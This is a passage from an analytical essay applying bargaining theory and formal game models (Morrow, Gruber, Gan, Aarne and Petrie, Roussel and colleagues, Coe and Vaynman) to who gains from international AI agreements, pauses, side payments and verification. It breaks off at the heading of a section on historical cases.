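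That gives Grieco's argument limited support. The shift in power has to be very large, and Powell acknowledges that such a large shift may seem suspect, because a state that sees its position weakening can spend more on arms. How far the argument applies to AI depends on the form of the agreement. A consortium that trained B's engineers on the leading system could shift power a great deal. Under mutual recognition, A would share much less of its technology, so if A also rejected that form, it would more likely be holding out for better terms.

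### Why distributive conflict makes states hide what they know

In the models so far, the parties know what each deal is worth to them. With AI they often do not, because nobody is sure which tests predict dangerous behaviour or which limits would prevent it. They could reduce this uncertainty by sharing what they know. *Modeling the forms of international cooperation* (Morrow, 1994) examines why they might not share it.

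In his model, two parties have to coordinate on one of two options without being certain what situation they are in. They may be in a Battle of the Sexes, where each prefers a different option, or they may both prefer the same one. Each party has some private evidence and can send a message before choosing. Sending a message does not itself lower a party's payoff, and the message need not be honest.

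In a simplified version of the problem, two states, A and B, are choosing between their drafts of a safety standard. Safety aside, A's draft is worth 2 to A and B's draft is worth 1 to A. Whichever draft is safer adds an extra benefit, *s*, to both states. A's tests show that B's draft is safer, and B does not know this. If A reports the result, they adopt B's draft and A gets 1 + *s*. If A keeps quiet and B accepts A's draft, A gets 2. A therefore has a reason to be honest only if *s* is at least 1, the amount A loses by giving up its own draft. Because B knows this, it has reason to distrust A's evidence even when A is telling the truth.

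Morrow concluded that arrangements for cooperation can solve the problem of distribution or the problem of information, but not both. For instance, if a leader chooses the option and the other party follows, they no longer argue over which one to adopt, and the follower has no reason to deviate because the two would then fail to coordinate. But the follower withholds its evidence, since the leader could use it to pick the option the leader prefers.

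This conclusion may be too strong for some kinds of private information. *Information revelation and coordination using cheap talk in a game* (Ganguly and Ray, 2023) studies a Battle of the Sexes in which each player has private information about its own type, and shows that a fully honest equilibrium can exist. In a related laboratory game, reported in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), people told the truth about 80 per cent of the time. But players in these games reveal what they want, which is different from revealing evidence that the other side's proposal is better than their own.

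Morrow's result is also relevant to the order in which to build institutions. If governments set up a scientific panel first and expect its findings to determine which standard, threshold or inspectorate they later adopt, they have a reason to withhold unfavourable evidence from it. Similarly, a developer has a reason to withhold private test results if reporting them candidly would lead regulators to adopt a competitor's test as the standard.

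## How powerful parties change the bargaining before terms are set

Nash, Rubinstein and Fearon took the parties' outside options and the list of available agreements as given. A party with enough resources can change both before the talks begin, and so get a larger share without persuading anyone to concede it.

### Investing in a better outside option

In Nash's solution, a state with a better outside option gets a larger share, so states have a reason to invest in improving theirs. Suppose A and B can share 100, can pay each other freely, and would each get 10 alone. They get 50 each. Now suppose each can first spend 10 on an AI programme that raises what it would get alone from 10 to 40. If only A does this, A gets its 40 plus half of the 50 left after both outside options are covered, for a total of 65. B gets 35, and A has 55 after paying for the programme. The table gives all four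 cases, with A's payoff first.

| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 40, 40 | 55, 35 |
| **A does not invest** | 35, 55 | 50, 50 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both states invest and end up with 40 each instead of 50. They still split the gain evenly, as they would have if neither had invested.

A can get the same effect by making B's outside option worse. In this example, lowering it by 10 raises A's share by 5, as much as raising A's own outside option by 10 would. Restrictions on chip exports would work this way if they slowed B's AI programme, though they could backfire by giving B a reason to build its own chip industry. B may also weaken its own position. Once its companies have built factories and sales networks to serve A's market, B has more to lose if the talks collapse, and A can demand more.

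B has to know that A's alternative has improved, since a secret programme gives it no reason to concede. The alternative must also benefit A while the talks continue, or be good enough that A would leave, for the reasons Binmore and his co-authors gave. A large AI programme is not in itself evidence of any of this, because a state may want the technology anyway. It would count against the explanation if A's alternatives clearly improved and the terms on offer stayed the same.

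### Going ahead without the others

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber described a more drastic move, in which a few states take away the others' option of carrying on as before. If those few can set up an institution on their own, and its existence harms the states outside it, the others may choose to join even though they would have been better off if nobody had created it.

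In the following invented case, A and B can found an AI institution without C.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| A and B go ahead without C | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| C joins them | 65 | 65 | 30 |

C joins because 30 is better than 20, and nobody has to threaten it. It still ends up with 10 less than the 40 it had at the start, although the terms of entry look fair because C receives half of the 20 that its joining adds to the total. A and B could compensate C for its loss and still be well ahead, but they have no need to.

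The institution does not have to increase the total, either. Suppose A and B would get 51 each without C and 53 each if C joins, while C's payoffs stay the same. Both founders would still gain at every step, and C would still join, but the three states together would have 136 instead of the original 140. A treaty that every state signed freely may therefore have produced no cooperative gain, measured from before the founders acted.

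Gruber's argument holds only if the founders do better by themselves than under the old arrangement, as A and B do here with 60 instead of 50. Exclusion must also hurt the outsiders, and they must be unable to set up something equally good among themselves. Exclusion from a scientific panel would not hurt enough, because a state loses little by staying out of one. The trade restrictions proposed by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues are designed to hurt states that stay out, and they would also let the founders dictate terms to latecomers.

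Outsiders can weaken their position further by competing with each other. Gallagher, a specialist in international relations at Boston University, attributes Latin American trade treaties with the United States partly to unequal bargaining power and partly to a race to reach the American market first. Each new treaty makes holding out more damaging for the remaining countries, so a government may sign terms it would have refused if its neighbours had refused them too.

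Gruber's main cases were the European Monetary System, which France and Germany led, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Gruber's *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* suggested that many developing countries embraced free trade because they did not want to be left behind by their neighbours. On his account, Mexico would have preferred no regional agreement but could not ignore the one the United States and Canada already had.

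The evidence on Mexico is mixed. President Carlos Salinas started the three-way talks himself, and Cameron, in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, held that Mexico sought economic benefits from them. Salinas acted after the US–Canada agreement had taken effect, so his request fits both Cameron's explanation and Gruber's. Mexico's aims before that agreement are more informative, and it had already begun to cut its tariffs in the mid-1980s, which counts against Gruber. Canada may suit his argument better. According to Cameron, Canadian politicians expected neither large economic benefits nor more influence from a three-way deal, yet Canada joined. A separate deal between the United States and Mexico would have eroded the privileged access that Canada had just won.

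The founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a clearer example of the mechanism. *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity* (Goldstein and Sykes, 2025) describes how the major trading powers wanted every country to accept a single package that included new rules on services and intellectual property. They arranged to withdraw from the existing trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and enter the WTO, so a country that refused the package would lose the benefits of GATT membership instead of keeping the old arrangement. This shows how the founders got everyone to join, but not whether any particular country was worse off afterwards, which depends on what that country would have gained from an unreformed GATT.

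### Choosing the forum

*Forum choice* means picking or creating the body in which to negotiate an issue, to favour one's own terms. Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) explains that states often have a choice because many issues fall under a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no agreed hierarchy. If two of these institutions adopt conflicting rules, no higher authority decides which prevails.

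One example is the ownership of seeds, wild plants and the varieties that breeders develop from them. For centuries anyone could use these freely, and in 1983 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) declared them all the common heritage of mankind. Any state could join the FAO, and developing countries dominated it. The United States and, less strongly, the European Union wanted companies to be able to own what they developed, so they pursued this in the trade talks that led to the WTO. There they could tie intellectual property to access to rich markets, which developing countries wanted. The resulting WTO agreement requires members to protect new plant varieties through patents or another effective system.

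Developing countries also changed forums. By the late 1980s, many of them saw wild plants as a source of wealth and wanted sovereign rights over them and a share of the profits companies made from them. They added these demands to the talks on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which had begun as a conservation treaty. The convention and the WTO have broadly the same members, but their rules diverged because environment ministries dominated the convention and trade ministries dominated the WTO. The choice of forum can therefore affect which part of a government does the bargaining. For example, a science ministry might accept inspections of AI laboratories that a defence ministry would reject.

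Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argued that having many separate institutions mainly benefits powerful states. Weak states are numerous and want different things, so they need to trade votes across issues, which they can do only in a body with a broad agenda. Suppose there are four states, A, B, C and D, and that B, C and D each want a different concession. Each concession is worth 6 to the state that wants it and takes 1 from every other state. If one assembly handles all three issues, B, C and D can vote for the concessions together, and each gains 6 and loses 2. If three separate bodies handle the issues, each proposal has one supporter and three opponents, and all of them fail.

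Powerful states can also threaten to work through a different body when the current one becomes too responsive to its weaker members. Benvenisti and Downs listed other tactics with a similar effect, such as negotiating in one-off conferences, where coalitions have little time to form, and denying international officials and judges any independent authority. They thought the resulting fragmented system was partly deliberate, but accepted that much of it began by accident, as governments built separate institutions for new problems. Weak states have sometimes responded by linking agreements to one another and by supporting stronger tribunals.

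The history of plant resources supports part of this argument. Both sides moved between forums, but they were not equally free to stay out of the ones they disliked. The United States has never ratified the biodiversity convention, while few developing countries could do without the market access that came with the WTO. But Raustiala and Victor note that the United States did not get everything it wanted. FAO members later returned many common food crops to shared use, because enforcing property rights in them would have cost more than it was worth.

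Choosing a different forum helps a party only if the alternative body can affect what states do and the party can get enough others to join. Benvenisti and Downs would be wrong about who benefits if weak states regularly used new forums to change how strong states behave, rather than just to obtain texts that strong states ignore. New bodies don't always come from the strongest state. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) interpret China's proposed AI organisation as an attempt to contest the rules of existing Western-led institutions.

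An earlier choice of forum also limits later ones. Raustiala and Victor found that negotiators who faced several conflicting sets of rules and a public deadline tended to adopt vague language and postpone resolving the dispute. A specialised body without such a deadline could do nothing until the main parties had settled their differences. States that expect to move an AI dispute from one body to another may therefore get their preferred forum without getting clear terms.

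### Equal votes and unequal influence

A powerful state can often get its way even in a forum where it has no more votes than any other state. The GATT and the WTO made decisions by consensus, so any member present could block a proposal. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) examines why this rule produced results that favoured the United States and the European Community.

Steinberg distinguished two ways of bargaining under the same rule. In law-based bargaining, governments respect each other's right to object, and the outcome benefits everyone roughly equally. In power-based bargaining, strong states use pressure from outside the rules, such as threatening to close their markets, so the outcome favours them and may leave some members worse off. He found that governments opened trade rounds with law-based bargaining and closed them with power-based bargaining.

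Washington and Brussels, the two strongest members, controlled the agenda throughout, so the others mostly reacted to drafts that suited those two. Many poor countries also lacked the staff to attend every meeting, and could not object at the ones they missed. At the end of a round, a government could in principle still veto the whole package, but it had to consider what the strong states would do next, because the WTO's founders had shown that they could leave and start again.

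Steinberg argues that strong states keep the consensus rule, even though they have to work around it, because it gives them information. Weaker members' objections show which proposals they will tolerate, and strong states can use this when they draft the next text. The same could be true of an AI agency with equal votes. In the earlier example of four agreement forms, state A got only 30 from an inspectorate with equal votes, but that assumed B could use its vote freely. A would get more if it controlled the drafts and could credibly threaten to leave.

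Informal control of this kind depends on the leading powers agreeing with each other and on the others having more to lose from a breakdown. If weaker members often blocked packages that the leaders jointly supported, there would be reason to doubt this control. They did block one at the WTO's 2003 meeting in Cancún, where, as an essay in New Left Review recounts, a group of developing countries refused to accept the American and European interpretation of the agenda. This prevented a result they disliked but did not get them the farm reforms they wanted.

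China's rise weakened the leaders' control further. Goldstein and Sykes point out that any new WTO rule aimed at Chinese industrial policy would need the consent of China and its allies. The United States, which had benefited from consensus in the GATT, came to see it as an obstacle. An AI agency that included both countries would have this problem from the start, since neither could press the other into consensus as easily as it could press a small trading state.

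### Arriving with the technical draft

States and companies can also gain an advantage by doing the technical work early. In *Setting International Standards* (2003), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe examined this in the private organisations that write most international product standards. A common standard helps all producers, but those whose products already fit it have little to change, while the rest must redesign theirs. Producers therefore want to agree on a standard but prefer different ones, much as in the Battle of the Sexes. When one party brings a complete and tested draft, that draft becomes the obvious one to agree on, and the committee may have settled the main points by the time others object.

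Mattli and Büthe argued that European firms were better placed than American ones to influence international standards, despite the United States' economic power. In each European country, one national body typically coordinates the work and passes information between firms and the international committees. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, many of which compete with each other, so its firms often heard about proposals late and had no single channel for responding. The European advantage came from how well domestic institutions fitted the international ones, and market size alone could not make up for a poor fit.

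Early preparation matters most when one international body is the recognised standard-setter and late changes to a draft are difficult. It matters less if a company's product is so dominant that everyone adopts its design whatever the committee decides. One could test this argument by comparing proposals of similar technical quality. If committees adopted late, poorly prepared proposals as often as early ones, preparation would not explain who wins. For AI, the developers are often the ones with a working draft, because they have already built tests for their own models. A government that wants different tests would have to pay to develop them before the talks begin.

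### Do the rules also bind the strong?

Institutionalists, who study how common rules help states cooperate, accept that power affects the terms but think rules also limit what strong states can do later. A weaker state may reasonably accept a smaller share in return for knowing what it will get. Suppose that without fixed rules, B has an equal chance of getting 60 or 20, for an average of 40. A binding agreement gives it only 35. But if predictable terms lead its companies to invest, and this is worth another 10, B gets 45 and is better off with the agreement.

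Stephen Krasner accused institutionalists of neglecting conflict over who gains. In *Stephen Krasner*, Robert Keohane (2010), a leading institutionalist, concluded that Krasner and the institutionalists differed in emphasis, not logic. Krasner had conceded that his argument was compatible with theirs. Keohane suggested that Krasner's position could be called "distributionally sensitive institutionalism" as easily as realism, the school that explains world politics mainly by state power.

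He also drew on Krasner's earlier work to show that institutions gain some independence from the states that founded them. They change slowly because members have put resources into them that they can't recover, and often have no alternative. They can also alter what states want and how much power each has. Keohane added that exercising power without authority, when others don't accept one's right to rule, takes a lot of resources and is hard to sustain. A leader that forced an AI agreement on others might have to put more resources into policing it than one that offered better terms.

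Gruber could accept nearly all of this. In his account, too, outsiders join because joining is better than staying out, and they may value the certainty of membership once inside. The disagreement is about whether they would have preferred that the institution never exist, which a state's decision to join or remain does not show. Better evidence would be what the state sought before the founders acted, or whether it left once leaving would do it little harm.

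The WTO's record is mixed evidence on whether rules bind powerful states. Under the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The WTO removed that right, and its Appellate Body then ruled against the United States on several politically sensitive matters, including how the country calculated duties on goods sold below a fair price. American officials believed that some of these rulings took away what they had won in negotiation, which is good evidence that the rules constrained a powerful member. But successive US administrations then blocked the appointment of judges until the Appellate Body could no longer function, and Goldstein and Sykes write that the United States has now in effect withdrawn.

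They conclude that trying to restrain powerful countries with rigid rules was a mistake, and that the GATT lasted because it let governments bend the rules under political pressure. That flexibility favoured strong states, so a weaker state that had accepted a smaller share in return for certainty would get less of that certainty. In the example above, suppose B's companies have committed themselves to A's market, and B would get only 20 if A abandoned the agreement. B would then be better off without the agreement if it thought A was more than 20 per cent likely to abandon it.

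## Models of AI agreements and what they say about who gains

The theories discussed so far come from work on trade, money and arms control. Since 2025 several researchers have modelled agreements on AI itself, usually a pause in development by two rival states. Most of them take the terms as given and work out whether both states would sign and comply. Their results still help show who gains, because they have to assume what each state keeps under the agreement, and that assumption largely determines which state is hard to satisfy.

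### A pause that gets harder to police

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower that consider halting work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

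The two states bargain only over the intensity of monitoring. The leader proposes a level and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each state pays its own monitoring costs in advance and then decides whether to pause or secretly continue. More intense monitoring raises the chance that a secret programme is discovered while the other state can still restart its own in response.

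The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gan's main example, each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, before monitoring costs, and 1 from a race. A state gets 3.2 from a successful secret breakout and 0.6 if it waits while its rival breaks out.

Monitoring has to be intense enough to deter a breakout. Suppose it produces *m* findings per month on average, and the other state has a response window of *w* months. A cheat then escapes discovery in time with probability e^(−*mw*). A successful breakout pays 2.2 more than a race, and mutual restraint pays 1.5 more, so complying is at least as good as cheating if

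2.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5.

This requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Each state's monitoring cost must also be no more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Gan sets the cost at 27 per unit, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is therefore possible only when the window *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause because Gan assumes that installed computing power keeps doubling every six months, even though neither state uses it to build better models. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same models as on the first day but much more computing power, so it overtakes the paused leader sooner. Its catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. At month 18.9 it drops below 6.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more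 than cooperation is worth, although the visible gap between the two states has not changed.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |

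Matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe only while both states comply, so each gains more from the agreement and has less reason to cheat. The 31.8-month figure depends partly on the proposed pause lasting 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheating state could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

The states have nothing to bargain over, even though the leader makes the offer, because monitoring costs both of them money and both want the lowest level that deters cheating. The leader proposes that level. Gan fixes in advance how much control of AI each state would have and how much each pays for monitoring. The model therefore shows when an agreement is enforceable and worth joining, but not how states would choose among several such agreements. Even when an agreement meets both conditions, the states may still race, because a state that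 expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

Gan's standard of deterrence is also not very demanding. On the first day, the cheapest monitoring that meets it would catch a breakout in time in only 32 per cent of cases. The agreement holds because a state gains nothing on average by attempting a breakout, but a government that feared losing its position altogether would probably insist on a higher chance of catching one in time and have to pay for more monitoring.

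Gan fixes each state's payoffs and leaves out renegotiation. Both simplifications matter more as the pause goes on. On the first day, each state's payoff from the pause, net of monitoring costs, is 0.64 higher than its payoff from a race. At month 18, it is only 0.04 higher. If one state then demanded even slightly better terms, the other could prefer to race. Gan notes that repeated renewals could also help, because states that expect to keep dealing with each other have more reason to cooperate.

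The dates deserve little confidence. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the results depend heavily on the assumed risks. In the scenario behind the model, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather leave a breakout unanswered than restart the race. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible for the first six months, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28 per cent, the states gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from the growth of computing power under all the payoffs Gan tries.

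Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, those two states could not start a pause. A follower that delays signing because it expects better terms once it has caught up may therefore find that an agreement can no longer be enforced.

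### Which side is harder to persuade

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, consider agreements that rely on AI chips able to prove how their owners have used them. They value an agreement that both sides keep at 1 for each side. Winning a race is worth *U*, a race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the state that defects first wins with probability *q*. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0, a simplification they admit is unrealistic. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice if

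*U*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning.

A state that is already ahead has less reason to join an agreement than to stay in one. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1, so it would stay out. Aarne and Petrie point out that the value of 1 assumes a very equal agreement, and that the laggard could offer concessions to bring the leader in.

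They do not say how large the concessions would be, and in their model the two states could seriously dispute the size. The race is worth only 0.27 to the laggard. If the states could transfer value freely, they would have 2 to share under the agreement and 1.35 without it, a gain of 0.65. The leader would join for a concession of just over 0.08, but the laggard would still gain from signing if it conceded almost 0.73. Nash's rule would give the leader about 1.4 and the laggard about 0.6.

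Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. In their model, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work, and pausing to make it as safe as possible. The states do not negotiate terms. Racing makes a state faster, but if that state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

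If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)] × *P* − 1.

Here *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, measured against a benefit of 1 from winning safely. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. *s*, the safety level of a state that races, is 0.85, and *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. The capability gap enters the model through *P*, the rival's chance of winning if both pause.

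With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, two equal states would each match the other's pause if they thought a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the frontrunner instead has an 88 per cent chance of winning, it would match a pause however mild it thought a catastrophe would be, while the laggard would do so only if it thought a catastrophe at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling the uncertainty while keeping the same capability gap lowers the laggard's threshold to about 1.6, because it has a better chance of winning without cutting corners.

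Depending on these values, both states pause, both race, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. In a fourth case, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the result depends on whether the states trust each other. Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual pause is becoming more likely because concern about losing control of AI has grown, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but much weaker evidence that any government thinks losing control would be several times worse than losing the race, which a laggard well behind the frontrunner would have to believe in order to pause.

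The two models differ on who needs persuading because the equal agreement in Aarne and Petrie's model removes the leader's advantage, while the pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues preserves it. Under that pause, the leader still has an 88 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first. Gan's pause also preserves the lead, and there too the follower is harder to satisfy when the stakes are unequal. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. The leader may therefore need compensation to join a consortium that shares the leading technology, and the follower may need it to accept a freeze.

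### When the restrictions end

How long a freeze preserves the lead depends on how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this for a cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, assuming that China and the members of NATO sign. It compares the conditions under which the parties might raise the cap qualitatively, without a formal model. Finke judges each condition by how well it tracks the actual risk, how easily the parties can verify it, how much sovereignty it preserves and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but tracks the risk poorly. Progress in safety research tracks the risk best, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

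Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

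Each type of condition for raising the cap gives someone influence over when it rises. If the cap can rise only after a particular state joins a global AI project, that state can keep the cap in place by refusing to join. If the date is fixed, developers have time to prepare for a race and know when to lobby governments. If the condition is an absence of AI-related incidents, anyone who wants the cap to stay has a reason to cause one.

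States in different positions may also prefer different conditions for lifting the cap. Finke expects a leader with a larger lead to care more about accuracy and less about ease of verification, assuming it mainly wants to reduce risk. A leader with other motives could prefer the same conditions because they leave more room to argue that they have been met.

Leaving the conditions until later makes the agreement easier to sign but moves the hardest bargaining to the end of the term. Since the agreement would lapse if the parties could not agree, the state with the best prospects in a renewed race would then have the strongest bargaining position. Gan's results suggest that five years is also a long time to keep a pause enforceable, though the comparison is rough because a cap on computing power would let AI go on improving in other ways.

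Aarne and Petrie describe a similar problem for chips that enforce the rules themselves. The chips would run software that expires after a set time, and certain states would have to approve each update. If the chips locked whenever those states disagreed, any one of them could demand large concessions, especially if it had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running. If one state's signature were enough to extend the old rules, a state that benefited from them would have little reason to accept new ones. If extensions needed a majority of three states, two could join together to make demands of the third.

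A fallback that allowed ordinary uses but blocked research on more advanced AI would weaken these threats, though Aarne and Petrie expect that such a fallback would be technically very difficult to build at first. The rule on expiry therefore works much like an outside option in the next round of talks.

### Side payments to leaders and followers

A leader that wants a follower to accept a freeze could share some of the benefits of its AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. The leader could share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data, trained staff and knowledge of training methods, give access to finished systems, or share money from company profits or taxes. It could make any of these conditional on the follower joining a safety agreement.

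In the model by Roussel and colleagues, benefits for the loser reduce the winner's advantage. In the example with the 88 per cent frontrunner, lowering that advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the laggard's threshold for pausing from 3.6 to 2.2. However, the model does not subtract the cost of these benefits from the winner's payoff, so it cannot show whether a leader would be willing to provide them.

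Adding a side payment to Gan's example shows roughly when such a payment would be worthwhile. If the leader expects 60 per cent of the control after a race, it gains 1.62 from cooperating and the follower gains 1.38, before monitoring costs. Cooperation is then supportable only until month 2.9. If the leader promises the follower 0.12, payable only if both keep the agreement, each gains 1.5. Cooperation is then supportable until about month 11, because the follower has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring.

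Side payments in the form of chips or knowledge of training methods could undermine the agreement they are meant to support, because they would help a follower catch up and leave the leader less time to respond to cheating. Gan finds that halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so faster spread should shorten it. Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology encourages a laggard to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

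Access through the leader's own servers is safer for the leader, because it can cut off that access, but this risk makes the offer worth less to the follower. Money does not directly help the follower catch up unless the follower spends it on AI research. A government would also depend on its developers for much of what it offered.

Followers have good reason to doubt promises of later benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a country relied on the benefits, the leader could withdraw them, leaving the country more vulnerable than before, or use them to force changes in its policies. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a different concession, a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. A penalty that would deter the United States from breaking the promise today might no longer do so after AI had made it much richer and stronger, and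 a later government might have different intentions. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that AI will give anyone such dominance, or expect any dominance to be temporary. Followers can rely most on benefits that the leader cannot take back, such as chips already delivered, but the leader also has the most reason to withhold these.

Other states could also compensate the leader. Dennis and colleagues mention diplomatic support, larger markets for its companies and help in enforcing its export controls. An ally or a smaller state might offer these. A rival would be unlikely to help enforce controls aimed at itself, so it would more likely have to make concessions within the agreement, such as extra votes for the leader or more intrusive inspections on its own territory.

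### Is verification the real obstacle?

One objection is that this bargaining does not matter if states cannot check whether their rivals are complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the danger of being inspected. In their model, one state may build weapons, and the other may respond by arming or going to war. An agreement would let both states avoid these outcomes, and how they divide the gains does not affect whether an agreement is possible.

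The result depends instead on how much the inspecting state can see. It has to see enough to catch cheating, but if it sees too much, it may learn how to defeat the other state and gain more by doing so than by keeping the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if some level of openness would expose cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections posed no danger, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected state could open itself up as much as necessary.

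They support this with three sets of cases, covering arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In one case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him, and he feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

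Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. France insisted on inspections for any limits on air and land forces. Britain opposed inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. It agreed on the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, after proposing a narrower system that included a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

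These cases are strong evidence that the danger of inspections can block an agreement that would benefit both sides. In the INF talks, disputes over verification continued after the parties had settled the size and scope of the limits. The cases are weaker evidence that distribution does not matter, because Coe and Vaynman leave that problem out of their model by letting one state make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Fearon's selection effect also makes the two obstacles hard to compare, since states that cannot verify an agreement rarely reach serious talks about terms. A better test would measure how often states failed to agree even when both sides accepted the means of verification.

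### How verification divides the costs

Coe and Vaynman regard the budget for inspections as usually negligible compared with the cost of arming. In Gan's model, by contrast, the cost of monitoring determines when cooperation ends. Gan counts only resources in that cost and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets. If Coe and Vaynman are right, it would be more realistic to include that danger, which could differ greatly between the two states.

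Suppose that each unit of monitoring costs the leader 54, because it has more secrets to lose, and still costs the follower 27. Deterring a breakout on the first day would cost the leader 1.72 and the follower 0.86. The leader gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so it would refuse, even though the two states' combined gain of 3 would exceed their combined cost of 2.58. The follower could solve this by paying the leader in advance. The leader would need at least 0.22, and the follower could offer up to 0.64 without losing from the deal, so they could still disagree about the amount. An outside observer who saw only the leader's refusal of inspections might conclude that the agreement was impossible to verify.

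The method of verification affects who bears these burdens. The United States favoured inspections during the Cold War because it thought its open society already put it at a disadvantage against the more closed Soviet Union. A neutral body that reported only whether each state was complying could protect both sides' secrets. But experience in Iraq suggests that a state would have less reason to trust such a body if its rival had the better intelligence service.

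Chips that report on their own use raise the same question about whose technology the other side has to trust. Adopting an existing commercial design would be quick, but Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers often cut back on security testing to release products sooner. The security features may also depend on one manufacturer's proprietary systems, which would make them hard for competitors to copy. A joint design would take longer but make it harder for either side to hide a weakness. If the states could not work together, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent, which chip buyers would presumably pay.

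States would also have to choose between chips that only report violations and chips that prevent them. With reporting alone, both states keep chips that they can quickly redirect if the agreement collapses, which favours the state with more chips. Chips that block forbidden uses remove this advantage. But if one state finds a way around the block, it could gain a large lead while its rival remains bound by the rules.

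AI also has many civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. The interwar powers faced this problem with aircraft, since factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. AI data centres raise the same problem because their chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would need access to commercial facilities, and the developers that use them would bear much of the burden, including the risk of exposing their trade secrets. A developer could therefore oppose one method of verification and accept another, even if its government thought both were good enough.

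## Historical cases in radio, satellites and nuclear energy

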